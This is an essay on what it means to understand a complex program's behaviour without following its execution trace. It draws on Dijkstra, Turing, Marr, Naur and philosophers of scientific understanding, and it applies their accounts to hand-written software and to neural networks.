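# What it means to understand a complex program's behaviour at a high level

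## Why nobody understands a large program step by step

Understanding a program at a high level means knowing how it generally behaves, and why, without having to follow each step of its execution. Programmers claim to understand software they maintain in this way, and researchers claim the same, more cautiously, about neural networks. Hardly anyone understands a large program step by step, because a computer takes more steps in a second than a person could read in a year. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what high-level understanding is. They first developed these accounts for software written by hand, and now also have to apply them to neural networks, which nobody wrote line by line.

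### Programs, behaviour and traces

A program is a set of instructions that a machine can carry out, and its input is the data it receives when it runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the example of a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. The app keeps a list of call-centre numbers, updates it every few days, checks each incoming number against it, and blocks the call if it finds a match.

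Claims about a program's "behaviour" vary widely in scope. They can be about a single output, such as a call-blocking app blocking the call that came at noon. They can be about the pattern over all inputs, meaning what the app would do for every possible number and every possible state of its block list. Or they can be about a tendency in a kind of situation, such as letting new call centres through in the days before the list is refreshed. People who say they understand a program often have a tendency in mind, which a single run can't show.

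An execution trace is the full record of the steps a program takes on one input. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel, 2026) describes it as every statement in the order in which it ran, along with the values of its variables. Even a small program's trace can be too long for a person to read. In Microsoft's *Time travel debugging* (2019), the engineer Axel Souchet reported recording about 1.97 million instructions from ping.exe, a small utility that checks whether another computer answers. Reading them at one instruction a second, day and night, would take almost 23 days. The manual for the same recording tool, Microsoft's *Time Travel Debugging*, gives a rule of thumb of 5 to 50 megabytes of trace for each second a program is active.

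Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel want programmers to have traces anyway, at least for programs of up to a few thousand lines that finish in a few seconds. They estimate that running a Python program for two seconds would produce about two gigabytes of trace, which a computer can search in roughly the time it took to produce. To make so much data manageable, they propose searches, bookmarks and a way to fold a whole function call into one line, though they have yet to test these on users. A reader who folds a call accepts what the function returned and ignores how it got there, and so is no longer following the program step by step.

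A learned model is a program, such as a neural network, whose internal settings come from training rather than from a person. The code that runs a network is short and mostly multiplies and adds. Nearly everything distinctive about the network is in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Mistral Large 4, which a French company previewed in October 2026, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, or in use, at any one step (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). If each active parameter takes part in one multiplication for every fragment of a word the model produces, someone reading one multiplication a second would need more than 1,500 years per fragment. Each line would also be less informative than a line of an ordinary program's trace, because parameters lack the names that programmers give variables,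 such as "blocklist", which help a reader guess what they are for.

### Counting the paths

A trace shows what a program does on one input, but most claims about its behaviour are about many inputs. A program with thirty independent yes/no branches in a row has 2^30 possible paths, or about 1.07 billion. Reading all of them at one per second would take about 34 years, and each additional branch would double that time.

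Thirty branches give 2^30 possible paths only if the thirty questions are independent. *PathFuzzing* (2025) explains that each input follows exactly one path, while a path may have many inputs or none. If two of the questions both ask whether the caller is on the list, half of the combinations can never happen. So 2^30 is the maximum for thirty branches without loops. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of methods that run a program on symbols in place of particular inputs, points out that a loop whose length depends on the input can create a potentially infinite number of paths.

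Even a small program can have too many paths to follow one by one. *sail-x86* (2026), a formal model of a common family of processors, describes a single instruction that works on sixteen numbers at once. If the instruction's description contains one branch per number, it can produce 2^16 (65,536) paths. *sail-x86* reduced the number of paths by replacing most of the branches in such descriptions with ordinary data operations, without changing what the instructions did. The number of paths therefore depends partly on how the program is described.

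Many neural networks run nearly the same multiplications whatever the input, so they may have few paths in the ordinary sense. They are no easier to follow, because the differences between inputs show up in the values being multiplied instead.

### Dijkstra on size and structure

Edsger Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) treated size as the main difficulty. His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing every pair would take 2^54 multiplications, about 18 million billion. At some tens of microseconds each, he estimated that this would take more than 10,000 years. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second would finish in seven months. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, and testing all 2^128 pairs at the same speed would take about 10^22 years.

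The circuit will therefore perform only a negligible share of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. Nobody knows in advance which ones, so its users need every possible multiplication to be correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing a sample of them, with the circuit treated as a black box, could never establish this, and that the only hope was to look at how the circuit was built.

He applied the same thinking to programs with many parts. If each of N parts has probability p of being correct, the whole has a probability of something like

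P = p^N.

If each of a program's N parts independently has probability p of being correct, the whole program is correct with probability p^N. When p is 0.99, that is about 0.37 for 100 parts and about 0.00004 for 1,000. For a program of 1,000 parts to have a 90% chance of being correct, each part can have at most about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being faulty. Grouping the parts into bigger ones doesn't change the result, because p^(N/2) times p^(N/2) is still p^N.

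The formula is exact only if faults occur independently in the parts and the whole works just when every part does. Dijkstra's *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969, makes the stronger claim that the probability "will not exceed" p^N. This is wrong in general, because mistakes can cluster. If the only possible fault were one misreading of the specification that spoiled all 100 parts together, the whole would be right 99 times in 100. The probability can also be lower than p^N, because a programmer can put correct parts together badly. The formula is better as a warning about scale than as an estimate, and the warning applies to readers too. Someone who is 99 per cent reliable about each of 100 parts has, on the same assumptions, a 37 per cent chance of being right about them all.

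What can a person do instead? Dijkstra named three mental aids: enumeration, mathematical induction and abstraction. A short program from the *Notes* shows them at work. It finds the remainder of a divided by d, using only doubling, halving and subtraction:

1. Set r to a, and set a second variable, dd, to d.
2. Double dd until it is larger than r.
3. Halve dd. If dd is now no larger than r, subtract it from r. Repeat until dd is back to d.

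For a = 100 and d = 7, dd rises through 14, 28 and 56 to 112. As dd comes back down, r drops from 100 to 44, then 16, then 2, where it stays, so the remainder is 2.

That trace is readable, but it doesn't show whether the program works for 101 or for nine million. Enumeration, which means going through the cases, settles a single round of step 3. Suppose r is smaller than dd when the round begins. After the program halves dd, r is smaller than twice the new dd. If r is at least dd, the subtraction brings it below dd. Otherwise r is already below dd and nothing needs doing. These two cases cover every number. Induction extends the result to the whole loop, because if one round keeps r below dd, any number of rounds will. When the loop ends, dd equals d, so r lies between 0 and d. The program has only subtracted multiples of d from a, so r must be the remainder. Finally, abstraction lets a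 programmer use "the remainder of a by d" inside something larger without thinking about the doubling again.

Anyone who has followed that argument knows what the program does on inputs nobody has tried, and knows why.

*Structured programming* calculates how much reasoning a reader avoids by summarising parts of a program. If the program has N if-then-else choices in a row, a reader who doesn't summarise has to consider 2^N routes of N steps each, or N × 2^N steps in total. A reader who first works out the net effect of each choice needs two steps per choice, one for each branch, and then N more to combine the results, or 3N in total. With thirty choices, that is 90 steps instead of about 32 billion.

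In the section of the *Notes* on understanding programs, Dijkstra explained how a programmer can understand a program without following every step. A program's text is static, while its computations unfold in time, and the claim that a program is correct is a claim about the computations. He therefore wanted the text and the computations to correspond as closely as possible. His programs would use only sequences, choices and repetitions, each with one entry and one exit, so that a reader could treat any block as a single action and ignore the path taken inside it. He also wanted a way to describe how far a running computation had progressed. Counting the steps since the start identifies every moment uniquely, but he called this "utterly unhelpful" because the count has no connection to the text. The step numbers in a raw trace have the same problem. Progress can instead be described by a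 place in the text, a counter for each loop in progress and a record of which procedure calls are under way.

Dijkstra was frank about how little he had shown. He called his claim about ease of understanding unproven, and he had tried his methods only on fairly small programs. The saving also has conditions. Each block needs a net effect that somebody can state briefly; if the statement is unwieldy, he conceded, the work explodes again. And his method was to begin with the abstract version and fill in the details, which is a different job from recovering an abstract version out of a finished program. (Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, later argued that much of what a programmer knows never gets into the text at all.)

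Learned models don't easily meet either condition. Training does not start from an abstract version, and nothing guarantees that any given group of parameters has a net effect that can be described in a sentence. A program is mechanistically transparent if it can be read as understandable parts that reduce, level by level, to its machinery. Researchers who pursue this transparency are trying to find such parts after training.

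### The teacher who cannot see inside

Twenty years before the *Notes*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He wrote that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it but could still, to some extent, predict what it would do. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, which people achieve "only with a struggle". Turing also saw that something must stay fixed while the machine learns, and that the rules that change are the humbler, temporary ones. In a neural network, the parameters change while the arithmetic stays fixed.

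Turing was making a forecast, as he had taught only one child machine a few things and did not count the experiment a real success. Seventy-six years later, the ignorance he expected is evident, and people can only partly predict how learning machines behave. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, found that even developers often have difficulty predicting how and why general-purpose models behave in certain ways.

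Small programs can be hard to understand too. The same paper describes one that Turing had put on the Manchester computer, which used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. Yet a teacher can partly predict the behaviour of a far more complicated pupil. How well an outsider can predict behaviour depends on whether it has a pattern that a person can pick up, and the length of the program is a poor guide to that.

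### One program, several descriptions

Turing's teacher and an engineer reading machine instructions may be describing the same machine at different levels. One can describe the remainder program by its purpose (finding what is left over), its algorithm (doubling, then halving), the instructions a processor executes, or the circuits that carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six such levels, from the intention behind a program down to its physical execution, and notes that what is specified at one level can be implemented in many ways at the level below. For example, a program that subtracts 7 from 100 fourteen times also arrives at 2, but its trace is entirely different. Somebody who knows only the purpose can predict the answers of both programs equally well, but won't know why the subtraction program is very slow when a is nine million.

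The best-known scheme of this kind comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who used three levels in *Vision* (1982) and illustrated them with a cash register. The top level is what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules for a fair bill (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, a refund cancels a purchase) define addition. The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The bottom level is the hardware. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, so some facts about a system need explaining at only one level. He counted a large computer program among the systems that need explaining at several levels, along with a bottle of gas, whose temperature and pressure nobody works out with an equation for each particle. He wanted the levels to connect,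 at least in principle, even where tracing the full connection is impractical.

People know the bottom level of a learned model exactly, since it is arithmetic, and they know something about the top, since they chose what to train for. They know little about most of the levels in between. A reader can, by contrast, work out every level of the remainder program in an afternoon. In some sense, a shopkeeper who has never thought about carrying digits also knows what the cash register does, and Turing's teacher knows what the pupil does. All of these people manage without the trace, but they do not all know the same things. What must be true of a person who understands a program's behaviour without the trace?

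## Is understanding an ability, or knowledge of an explanation?

Philosophers of science disagree about what a person needs to understand something, and they have mostly argued about gases and planets, seldom about software. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) sorts them into two camps. Manipulationists hold that understanding a thing requires, roughly, the ability to work with a theory or model of it (the ability view). Explanationists hold that it requires knowing a correct explanation of the thing (the explanation view). Finnur Dellsén has proposed an intermediate view, that understanding requires a grasp of what depends on what.

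### Seeing consequences without calculating them

The best-known ability view comes from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) calls a theory T, in at least one of its representations, intelligible to scientists in a given context if they "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". The idea dates back at least to 1927, when Werner Heisenberg wrote that physicists believe they understand a theory once they can think through, in outline, what experiments would show in every simple case, and have checked that using the theory never produces a contradiction (recounted in *Understanding and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, 2024).

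De Regt and Dieks's example is a gas in a sealed container. Kinetic theory describes the gas as many tiny particles in motion. Heating the gas makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) uses the same example to illustrate that anyone who assumes the particles exist can work out by qualitative reasoning whether the pressure will rise or fall. Finding the exact pressure still requires a calculation.

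Programs can be intelligible in this sense too. For example, somebody who grasps the design of Dijkstra's program for the remainder of a divided by d can see that making a twice as large adds one doubling and one halving, whereas a program that subtracts d repeatedly would need about twice as many subtractions. For a = 9 million and d = 7, the first program does 21 doublings and 21 halvings, and the second does 1,285,714 subtractions. The person would know that the gap was enormous before calculating these figures.

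The criterion is about theories, but a program usually has no theory in the physicist's sense. Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa suggest replacing "theory" with "representation", which also covers models. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) discuss this change because neuroscience has many models and few general theories. They also apply the criterion to simulations, which are programs. An astrophysicist who simulates a star may not see which assumptions shaped the result, and understands the simulation only after seeing this. Some astrophysicists get there by picturing how the star evolves, while others prefer a mathematical derivation.

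De Regt later changed what he required for understanding a phenomenon, as opposed to a theory. He and Dieks had first held that scientists can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. In 2017 he required an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. *A Precipice Below Which Lies Absurdity* (2018) calls this a strong revision. The leading ability view therefore now includes explanation, and its dispute with the explanation view is about whether the ability is also needed. De Regt also treats his criterion for intelligibility as sufficient but not necessary, so scientists who fail it might still have an intelligible theory by some other standard.

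### Knowing why, and knowing what depends on what

Khalifa is a prominent defender of the explanation view. Anna Elisabeth Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), sums up his position as the claim that scientific understanding is scientific knowledge of an explanation. She uses her own blond hair to illustrate the difference between knowing that something is so and understanding why. She can see that her hair is blond, but to understand why, she has to connect its colour with other things, such as genes and ancestors. Similarly, a user may notice that the call-blocking app lets new call centres through, but must know about the delay in refreshing its list to explain why.

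On Dellsén's account, which Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, quote and criticise, a person understands a phenomenon just in case he or she grasps "a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations" around it. Dellsén illustrates this with the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

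Here x is the density of hares and y the density of lynxes. Hares multiply at rate α when nothing eats them, and β measures how much lynxes reduce the hares' growth. Lynxes gain δ for each hare eaten and die at rate γ. A model of the dependencies would include the fact that hare population growth depends on both α and β. Leaving out lynx deaths would make the model less comprehensive, while believing that they made no difference to either population would make it less accurate. The model can also include facts about what does *not* depend on what. In software these are often the most useful facts, because a programmer who knows that blocking doesn't depend on the time of day can rule out the clock when looking for a fault.

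Linnemann and Michels object that a bare list of dependencies doesn't show that a rise in hares is always followed by a rise in lynxes, which the equations do show. They fix this by letting the model include how much one quantity changes when another does. The account needs the same change for programs, because hardly anyone would say that knowing that the output depends on the block list amounts to understanding the app.

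### The argument between the two camps

De Regt argues for his view from two premises, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* sets out like this:

1. Giving correct explanations is one of the aims of science.
2. Scientists need to use intelligible theories to give correct explanations.
3. So the aims of science require intelligible theories.

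An empiricist can deny that science aims at explanations for their own sake, and value them only as a means to predictions that fit the observations. The reviewer thinks de Regt should have answered this objection. It matters less in software, because people who maintain a program usually have to find out why it failed before they can repair it, whether or not explanations are valuable in themselves.

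De Regt supports the second premise with the way scientists build models. A theory doesn't settle which details to ignore or which approximations to make, so scientists have to judge, and judging well requires a feel for the theory. Khalifa replies that even if this is right, it shows only that understanding a deductive explanation requires skill in deductive reasoning, and he doubts that anyone needs a theory of understanding to learn that. He proposes a rival account that includes no special abilities, and argues that de Regt has given no reason to think it leaves anything out. Khalifa's reply works only if everyone who knows an explanation also has the skills to use it, which is doubtful.

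The argument for the explanation view is that understanding why something happens means having the right answer to a why-question. That answer is a correct explanation, and having it means knowing it, because a lucky guess is not understanding. Kelp supports the last step with the example of a thinker who makes up an account of how the Indian elephant evolved from tiny marine elephants on the floor of the Indian Ocean. She can elaborate the account, correct small errors in it and draw conclusions from it, but Kelp holds that this gives her no understanding of elephant evolution, even if the account happens to be true. De Regt can answer that an explanation has to fit the evidence, but his reviewer suspects that this requirement is too weak, because a just-so story invented to suit the facts can both fit the evidence and be consistent.

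Peter Lipton argued against the explanation view with Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies. If heavier things fall faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, yet the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone and so should fall faster. The contradiction shows that the speed of falling can't depend on weight. Lipton held that anyone who follows this argument understands why speed and weight are independent but has no explanation, because an argument by contradiction doesn't directly answer the why-question. Khalifa replied that knowing a good, correct explanation is the ideal, and that other understanding is better or worse depending on how closely it approaches the benefits of that knowledge. Dellsén's account can handle the case more easily, since the thought experiment shows that speed is independent of weight. Kelp adds that the case is also a problem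 for De Regt and Dieks, because the thought experiment doesn't supply a theory.

Kelp's main objection to the ability view relies on an imaginary being that knows everything, including every explanation, but can't draw inferences or make predictions. It doesn't need to, since it already knows all the results. Kelp thinks this being understands everything, so understanding can't require an ability. The case is coherent but a poor guide to human understanding, because nobody can memorise a program's output for every input. To know what the program will do on most inputs, a person has to be able to work it out.

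### Four hard cases

Suppose someone has a table of what the remainder program returns for every a and d from 1 to 1,000. She can predict the output perfectly within that range. On the explanation view, she doesn't understand the program, because the table contains no explanation. Her case is harder for the ability view, because looking up an entry takes no calculation. But each entry is a single exact number, and de Regt and Dieks's criterion concerns characteristic consequences, such as the fact that no remainder ever reaches d. She could discover that fact by studying the table. She would then know something about the function, which is the pattern linking inputs to outputs, but she still couldn't tell whether the program doubles or subtracts. The table also doesn't show what would happen if a line of the program were missing.

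In this literature, an oracle is an imaginary source of predictions that are always right. It could answer the question about the missing line, but De Regt and Dieks argued that scientists would still want to grasp where the predictions came from and to develop a feeling for what follows in concrete situations. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) agreed in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, and classed AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as such an oracle. They would say the same of a record-breaking battery material if chemists couldn't apply the principles behind it elsewhere without redoing the whole computation. According to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding*, the physicist David Deutsch has pointed out that people with an oracle would still need to know which experiments to ask it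 about.

Anyone who can run a program has something close to an oracle for it, since running the program shows what it does. The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, whom the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) quotes in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, hold that people understand a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. By the same standard, a person who has to run the program every time to find out what it will do does not understand it. They could use the runs to work out what depends on what, and would then understand the program to the extent that they had worked this out.

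The reciter has the opposite problem. Kelp describes a student who has memorised that gravitational acceleration depends on the net forces on an object and not on its mass. A student of programming might likewise have memorised that each round of the remainder program leaves r smaller than dd, and that dd ends up equal to d, but have no idea what would go wrong if the loop stopped one round early. (The answer would sometimes be too large by d.) On the ability view, he does not understand. A defender of the explanation view can say that he understands a little, which is hard to believe, or that he knows a true sentence without knowing the explanation it expresses. The second reply is better, but it makes the ability to draw inferences part of knowing an explanation, so the two views then differ little. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* treats moving from having an explanation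 to understanding it as a separate achievement, made by inference. Khalifa may be right that the skills involved are ordinary, but anyone who wants to find out whether the student understands still has to check that he has them.

Can a false model give understanding? Chirimuuta's draft of 2018, which has the same title, describes one from research on devices that let people move a robotic limb by brain activity alone. The device has to work out the intended direction of movement from the firing of neurons in the motor cortex. For nearly three decades researchers used a method that treats each neuron as having a preferred direction, with a firing rate of roughly

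rate = b + m cos(θ − θ₀),

where θ is the intended direction, θ₀ is the preferred one, and b and m are constants. The method adds up the preferred directions, giving more weight to neurons that fire more. It assumes that typical neurons follow the cosine curve and that their preferred directions are spread evenly, and neuroscientists now think both assumptions are false. The uneven spread causes clear errors when researchers reconstruct past movements from recordings. When a person is steering the limb live, the brain compensates.

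De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, would allow that the method gives understanding, because he makes intelligibility, not truth, the crucial condition. On the explanation view, a false account can't be knowledge. Much of this disagreement goes away if the user knows where the method works. Neurons may not follow a cosine curve, even though treating them as if they did works well for live control. A researcher who has learned only that neurons follow the curve will be surprised by recordings that don't fit it.

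Chirimuuta's larger claim is that, as neuroscientists have replaced such methods with neural networks, better prediction has stopped bringing better understanding. With a simple hand-built model of a visual neuron, a scientist can tell before calculating anything that more light in the region that excites the neuron will produce a stronger response. Neural networks predict far more accurately, but the function a network learns is encoded in its connection strengths, in a form the scientist can't read. Gao and Ganguli noted that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, the rule that trained it and its entire training history, yet still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, in The Transmitter, describes a network trained on simulated orbits that predicted how planets move but failed to uncover the laws behind the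 movement.

Chirimuuta limits the claim to networks that represent what neural systems compute. These networks fail to provide understanding of the brain because scientists can't follow the networks themselves. The trade-off need not be permanent. Intelligibility depends on people's skills and background knowledge, so better methods of reverse engineering could make the same network more intelligible.

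### Five tests

Someone who doesn't understand a program can pass a test of prediction by looking up the answers in a table, or a test of explanation by reciting a memorized explanation. It is much harder to pass all five tests below without understanding the program. Each test includes an answer that someone who understood the remainder program could give.

1. **Predict behaviour in outline.** De Regt and Dieks's criterion supports this one directly. *The answer will always be smaller than d.*
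2. **Say what would happen if things were different.** This follows from Dellsén's account, since a person who knows what depends on what can work out the effect of a change. *If the program skipped the doubling, it would never subtract anything and would return a unchanged.*
3. **Explain why.** Khalifa's view makes this central. *Subtracting multiples of d can't change the remainder, and the loop continues until what is left is below d.*
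4. **Change the program sensibly.** Daniel Wilkenfeld, another defender of the ability view, holds that people understand an object when they could adjust their mental representation of it in small ways to draw useful inferences about the object or to manipulate it. Peter Naur had already made modifying a program one of three abilities that show a programmer's grasp of it. *To get the quotient as well, start a counter at zero, double it in every round, and add one whenever the program subtracts.*
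5. **Say where the account stops holding.** Linnemann and Michels argue that scientific understanding often includes an awareness of the limits of one's models, and Alex Flint asks something similar of the stories people tell about artifacts. *If d is zero, the doubling never ends.*

The second answer depends on how the program handles its loop. When step 3 begins with dd still equal to d, a version that first checks whether it has finished will do no rounds. A version that halves first would behave differently, and a person who understands the program would ask which version it was.

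The tests provide evidence of understanding but don't define it. Kelp's all-knowing being would fail most of them. A person might also know exactly what change to make but be unable to write it in the right programming language, so the fourth test should be about choosing the change. Still, Krenn and colleagues prefer de Regt and Dieks's theory partly because it lets people judge understanding by its results, without inspecting how someone arrived at it. All five tests have that advantage.

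### How much, and for what

On Dellsén's account, understanding comes in degrees because a model of the dependencies can be more or less accurate and more or less comprehensive. One maintainer may have a rough model of a whole program and another an exact model of a tenth of it, and Dellsén's definition gives no way to weigh accuracy against comprehensiveness. It is often more informative to say which questions each maintainer can answer than who understands the program better.

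Kelp describes maximal understanding of a phenomenon as complete and fully connected knowledge of it, which a person can approach more or less closely. In his account, "she understands it" is true if she knows enough to perform the task that matters in the context. He borrows an example from Wilkenfeld in which primary-school teachers truthfully say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee appointing a professor of geography would have to say that the same person doesn't.

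De Regt holds that understanding is relative to people's skills. He and his colleagues use river deltas as one example. Geomorphologists study whether a fork in a river is stable, and geologists study how rivers shifted to new channels in the past. Early in this century, researchers recognised that an unstable fork is an important part of such a shift. But the two groups still have no general common understanding of their two theories, because each theory takes different skills and background knowledge to follow.

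Both kinds of relativity apply to programs. A user of the call-blocking app who knows about the delay in refreshing the list understands the app well enough to decide whether to rely on it. A security auditor would need to know what the app does with a forged number or a corrupted list, and might need training to follow the answer. Understanding is still not a matter of opinion, because once the auditors specify what the user must be able to do, they can find out whether she can do it.

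## The programmer's theory of a program

The programmers who have maintained a large program for years usually have the best claim to understand it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) called their knowledge a theory of the program, and considered this theory the main product of programming and the program's text secondary. He argued that programmers can never put all of the theory into documents, and that much of it is therefore lost when they leave.

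Naur used "programming" to mean both writing the first version of a program and making every later modification to it. He included modifications because a program supports some activity outside the computer, such as running a factory, and that activity keeps changing. Most of his evidence comes from people trying to modify or repair programs.

### Two cases

The first case was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a particular machine. Group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B had to write one for a slightly larger language, L + M, for a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A agreed to supply the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

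Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its proposals to group A. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler's structure already provided and that group A had discussed at length in the documentation. They relied instead on patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. With their help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it entirely ineffective.

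The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. Its producer adapted each copy to the customer's sensors and displays. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. To diagnose a fault, they relied almost entirely on their knowledge of the system and the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Other programmers, who ran particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff. They still regularly had problems because they misunderstood the documentation, and the fault-finders could easily solve them.

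Both cases are anecdotes that Naur had lived through or heard from people who had. The successful programmers had years of practice as well as whatever knowledge is hard to write down, and neither case separates the two. But the compiler case is stronger evidence than a case of poor documentation would be, because the documents contained the information group B needed and group B didn't see where it applied.

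### Ryle's notion of a theory

Naur took his notion of a theory from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle began with things people do intelligently, such as making jokes, talking grammatically or fishing. Somebody who fishes intelligently does it well, notices and corrects mistakes, and learns from other people's examples. Ryle denied that acting intelligently consists in following rules, because people can follow rules well or badly. If following rules well required more rules, following those well would require still more, and so on forever.

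A person has a theory, in this sense, if they can do something intelligently and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. The subject can be as ordinary as where to put the furniture. A theory includes knowing how general principles apply to particular cases. To have Newton's mechanics, for example, a person must not only know that force equals mass times acceleration but also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other situations where it applies.

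De Regt and Khalifa disagree about whether understanding is an ability or knowledge of an explanation. A theory in Ryle's sense involves both, since someone who has one must be able to both do the thing and explain it. Naur later turned against Ryle. In his Turing Award lecture, *Computing Versus Human Thinking*, he listed Ryle among the philosophers whose statements about mental life had no empirical support, and he preferred to describe knowing in terms of habits and dispositions. But he kept his account of programming, which doesn't depend on Ryle being right about the mind, because anyone can check whether a programmer can explain, justify and modify a program.

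### What a programmer with the theory can do

According to Naur, a programmer's knowledge goes beyond the documentation in at least three areas. The first is how the program relates to the world. The programmer can explain what each part of the program text corresponds to outside the computer, and how the program handles a given part of the world. In the call-blocking app, the list of numbers corresponds to the lines that call centres are using, and the time between updates reflects a guess about how quickly call centres switch to new ones. If a customer asks about callers who withhold their number, the programmer can point to the code that deals with them or say that there is none. Most of the world is irrelevant to any given program, and Naur held that only someone who understands the world beyond the program can decide what is relevant.

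The second area is justification. The programmer can explain why each part of the program is the way it is, such as why the app updates its list every few days and not every hour. The reason might be a calculation about battery life or a general rule of design. But somebody had to decide that the rule was relevant here, and Naur thought such decisions always rest ultimately on the programmer's direct, intuitive knowledge.

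Finally, the programmer can respond constructively to demands for change. Suppose a hospital's number is on the block list by mistake, and the app already combines two lists whenever it updates. A programmer could insert a special check for the hospital into the code that receives calls. Or she could notice that exceptions are another kind of list, and add that list where the app combines the others. Both changes let the hospital through, so a test of the app's behaviour wouldn't distinguish them. Naur argued that a change can be correct and still be an unintegrated patch, and that only someone with the theory can tell. He thought the program's long-term viability depended on recognising the difference, because patches pile up, as they did in group B's compiler.

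### Can programmers write the theory down?

Naur argued that a programmer's theory of a program cannot be expressed as rules, even in principle, mainly because the theory depends on seeing similarities. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur claimed that nobody can state criteria for such resemblances, any more than for resemblances between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine.

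Naur's examples are less convincing now that phones recognise their owners' faces and apps identify a song from a few seconds of a recording. Both do it by arithmetic, so explicit criteria for these similarities exist. For faces, the criteria are usually a very large number of parameters learned in training, and nobody could learn to recognise a face by reading them. If Naur meant that no set of rules can capture such a similarity, he was wrong. He may still have been right about rules that one programmer could write for another to follow, and his practical conclusions about documentation require only this narrower claim.

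A theory that can't be reduced to rules might still be conveyed in writing, because people learn to see similarities from examples, and a book can contain examples. Physics students work through problems about pendulums and planets until they can see how new problems resemble them. Naur himself said that the quality of a programmer's theory depends largely on familiarity with model solutions. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) rejects his conclusion outright and holds that well-composed prose is a highly effective way to convey the theory of a program.

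In the 1960s Naur had himself proposed writing more of a programmer's understanding into the text by adding "general snapshots", notes on how the variables' values are related at a particular point in the program. For Dijkstra's remainder program, one such note would be that r is smaller than dd at the end of every round. In his Turing Award lecture, Naur called these notes invaluable to human readers and said they had helped him find several errors in a program of Turing's.

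Code can also contain knowledge that a machine can check. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) gives a simplified example of code that calculates the radiation dose at a given depth in water. One comment records that a constant comes from a published table. Another records that a second constant came from a measurement on the treatment machine, and gives the date. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is wrong by 2 per cent or more. A newcomer could learn from this code what the constants stand for, where they came from and when to stop trusting them.

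The newcomer would not learn why an error of just under 2 per cent is acceptable, or when a single constant is too crude a replacement for the tables that real treatment planners use. Another comment could answer each of these questions, but the reader could then think of more. It is hard to name a piece of a programmer's knowledge that could not be written down, but nobody can write down in advance the answer to every question that a future change will raise. A programmer with the theory can answer many of them when they come up. This supports a weaker conclusion than Naur's: documents can convey much of a theory, but readers also need practice in applying them.

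### Dead programs

Naur concluded from the stronger version that a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and that it dies when that team breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. The death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with people who have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance.

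His paper is not quite consistent about reviving a dead program. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a theory from documentation alone, but soon afterwards describes revival as costly and frustrating, and warns that the new theory may differ from the original and fail to match the text. These statements are consistent if he meant that a new team can build a theory of an old program but can't be sure it is the one the original programmers had. He recommended discarding the old text and letting the new team solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more.

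Programmers often take over code from people who have left, and psychologists and computer scientists have studied how they come to understand it. Ruven Brooks's *Towards a Theory of the Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1983) proposed that readers start with a hypothesis about what the whole program does, break it into smaller hypotheses until these are specific enough to check, and then look for telltale features in the code. For example, a loop that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items suggests that the program is sorting something.

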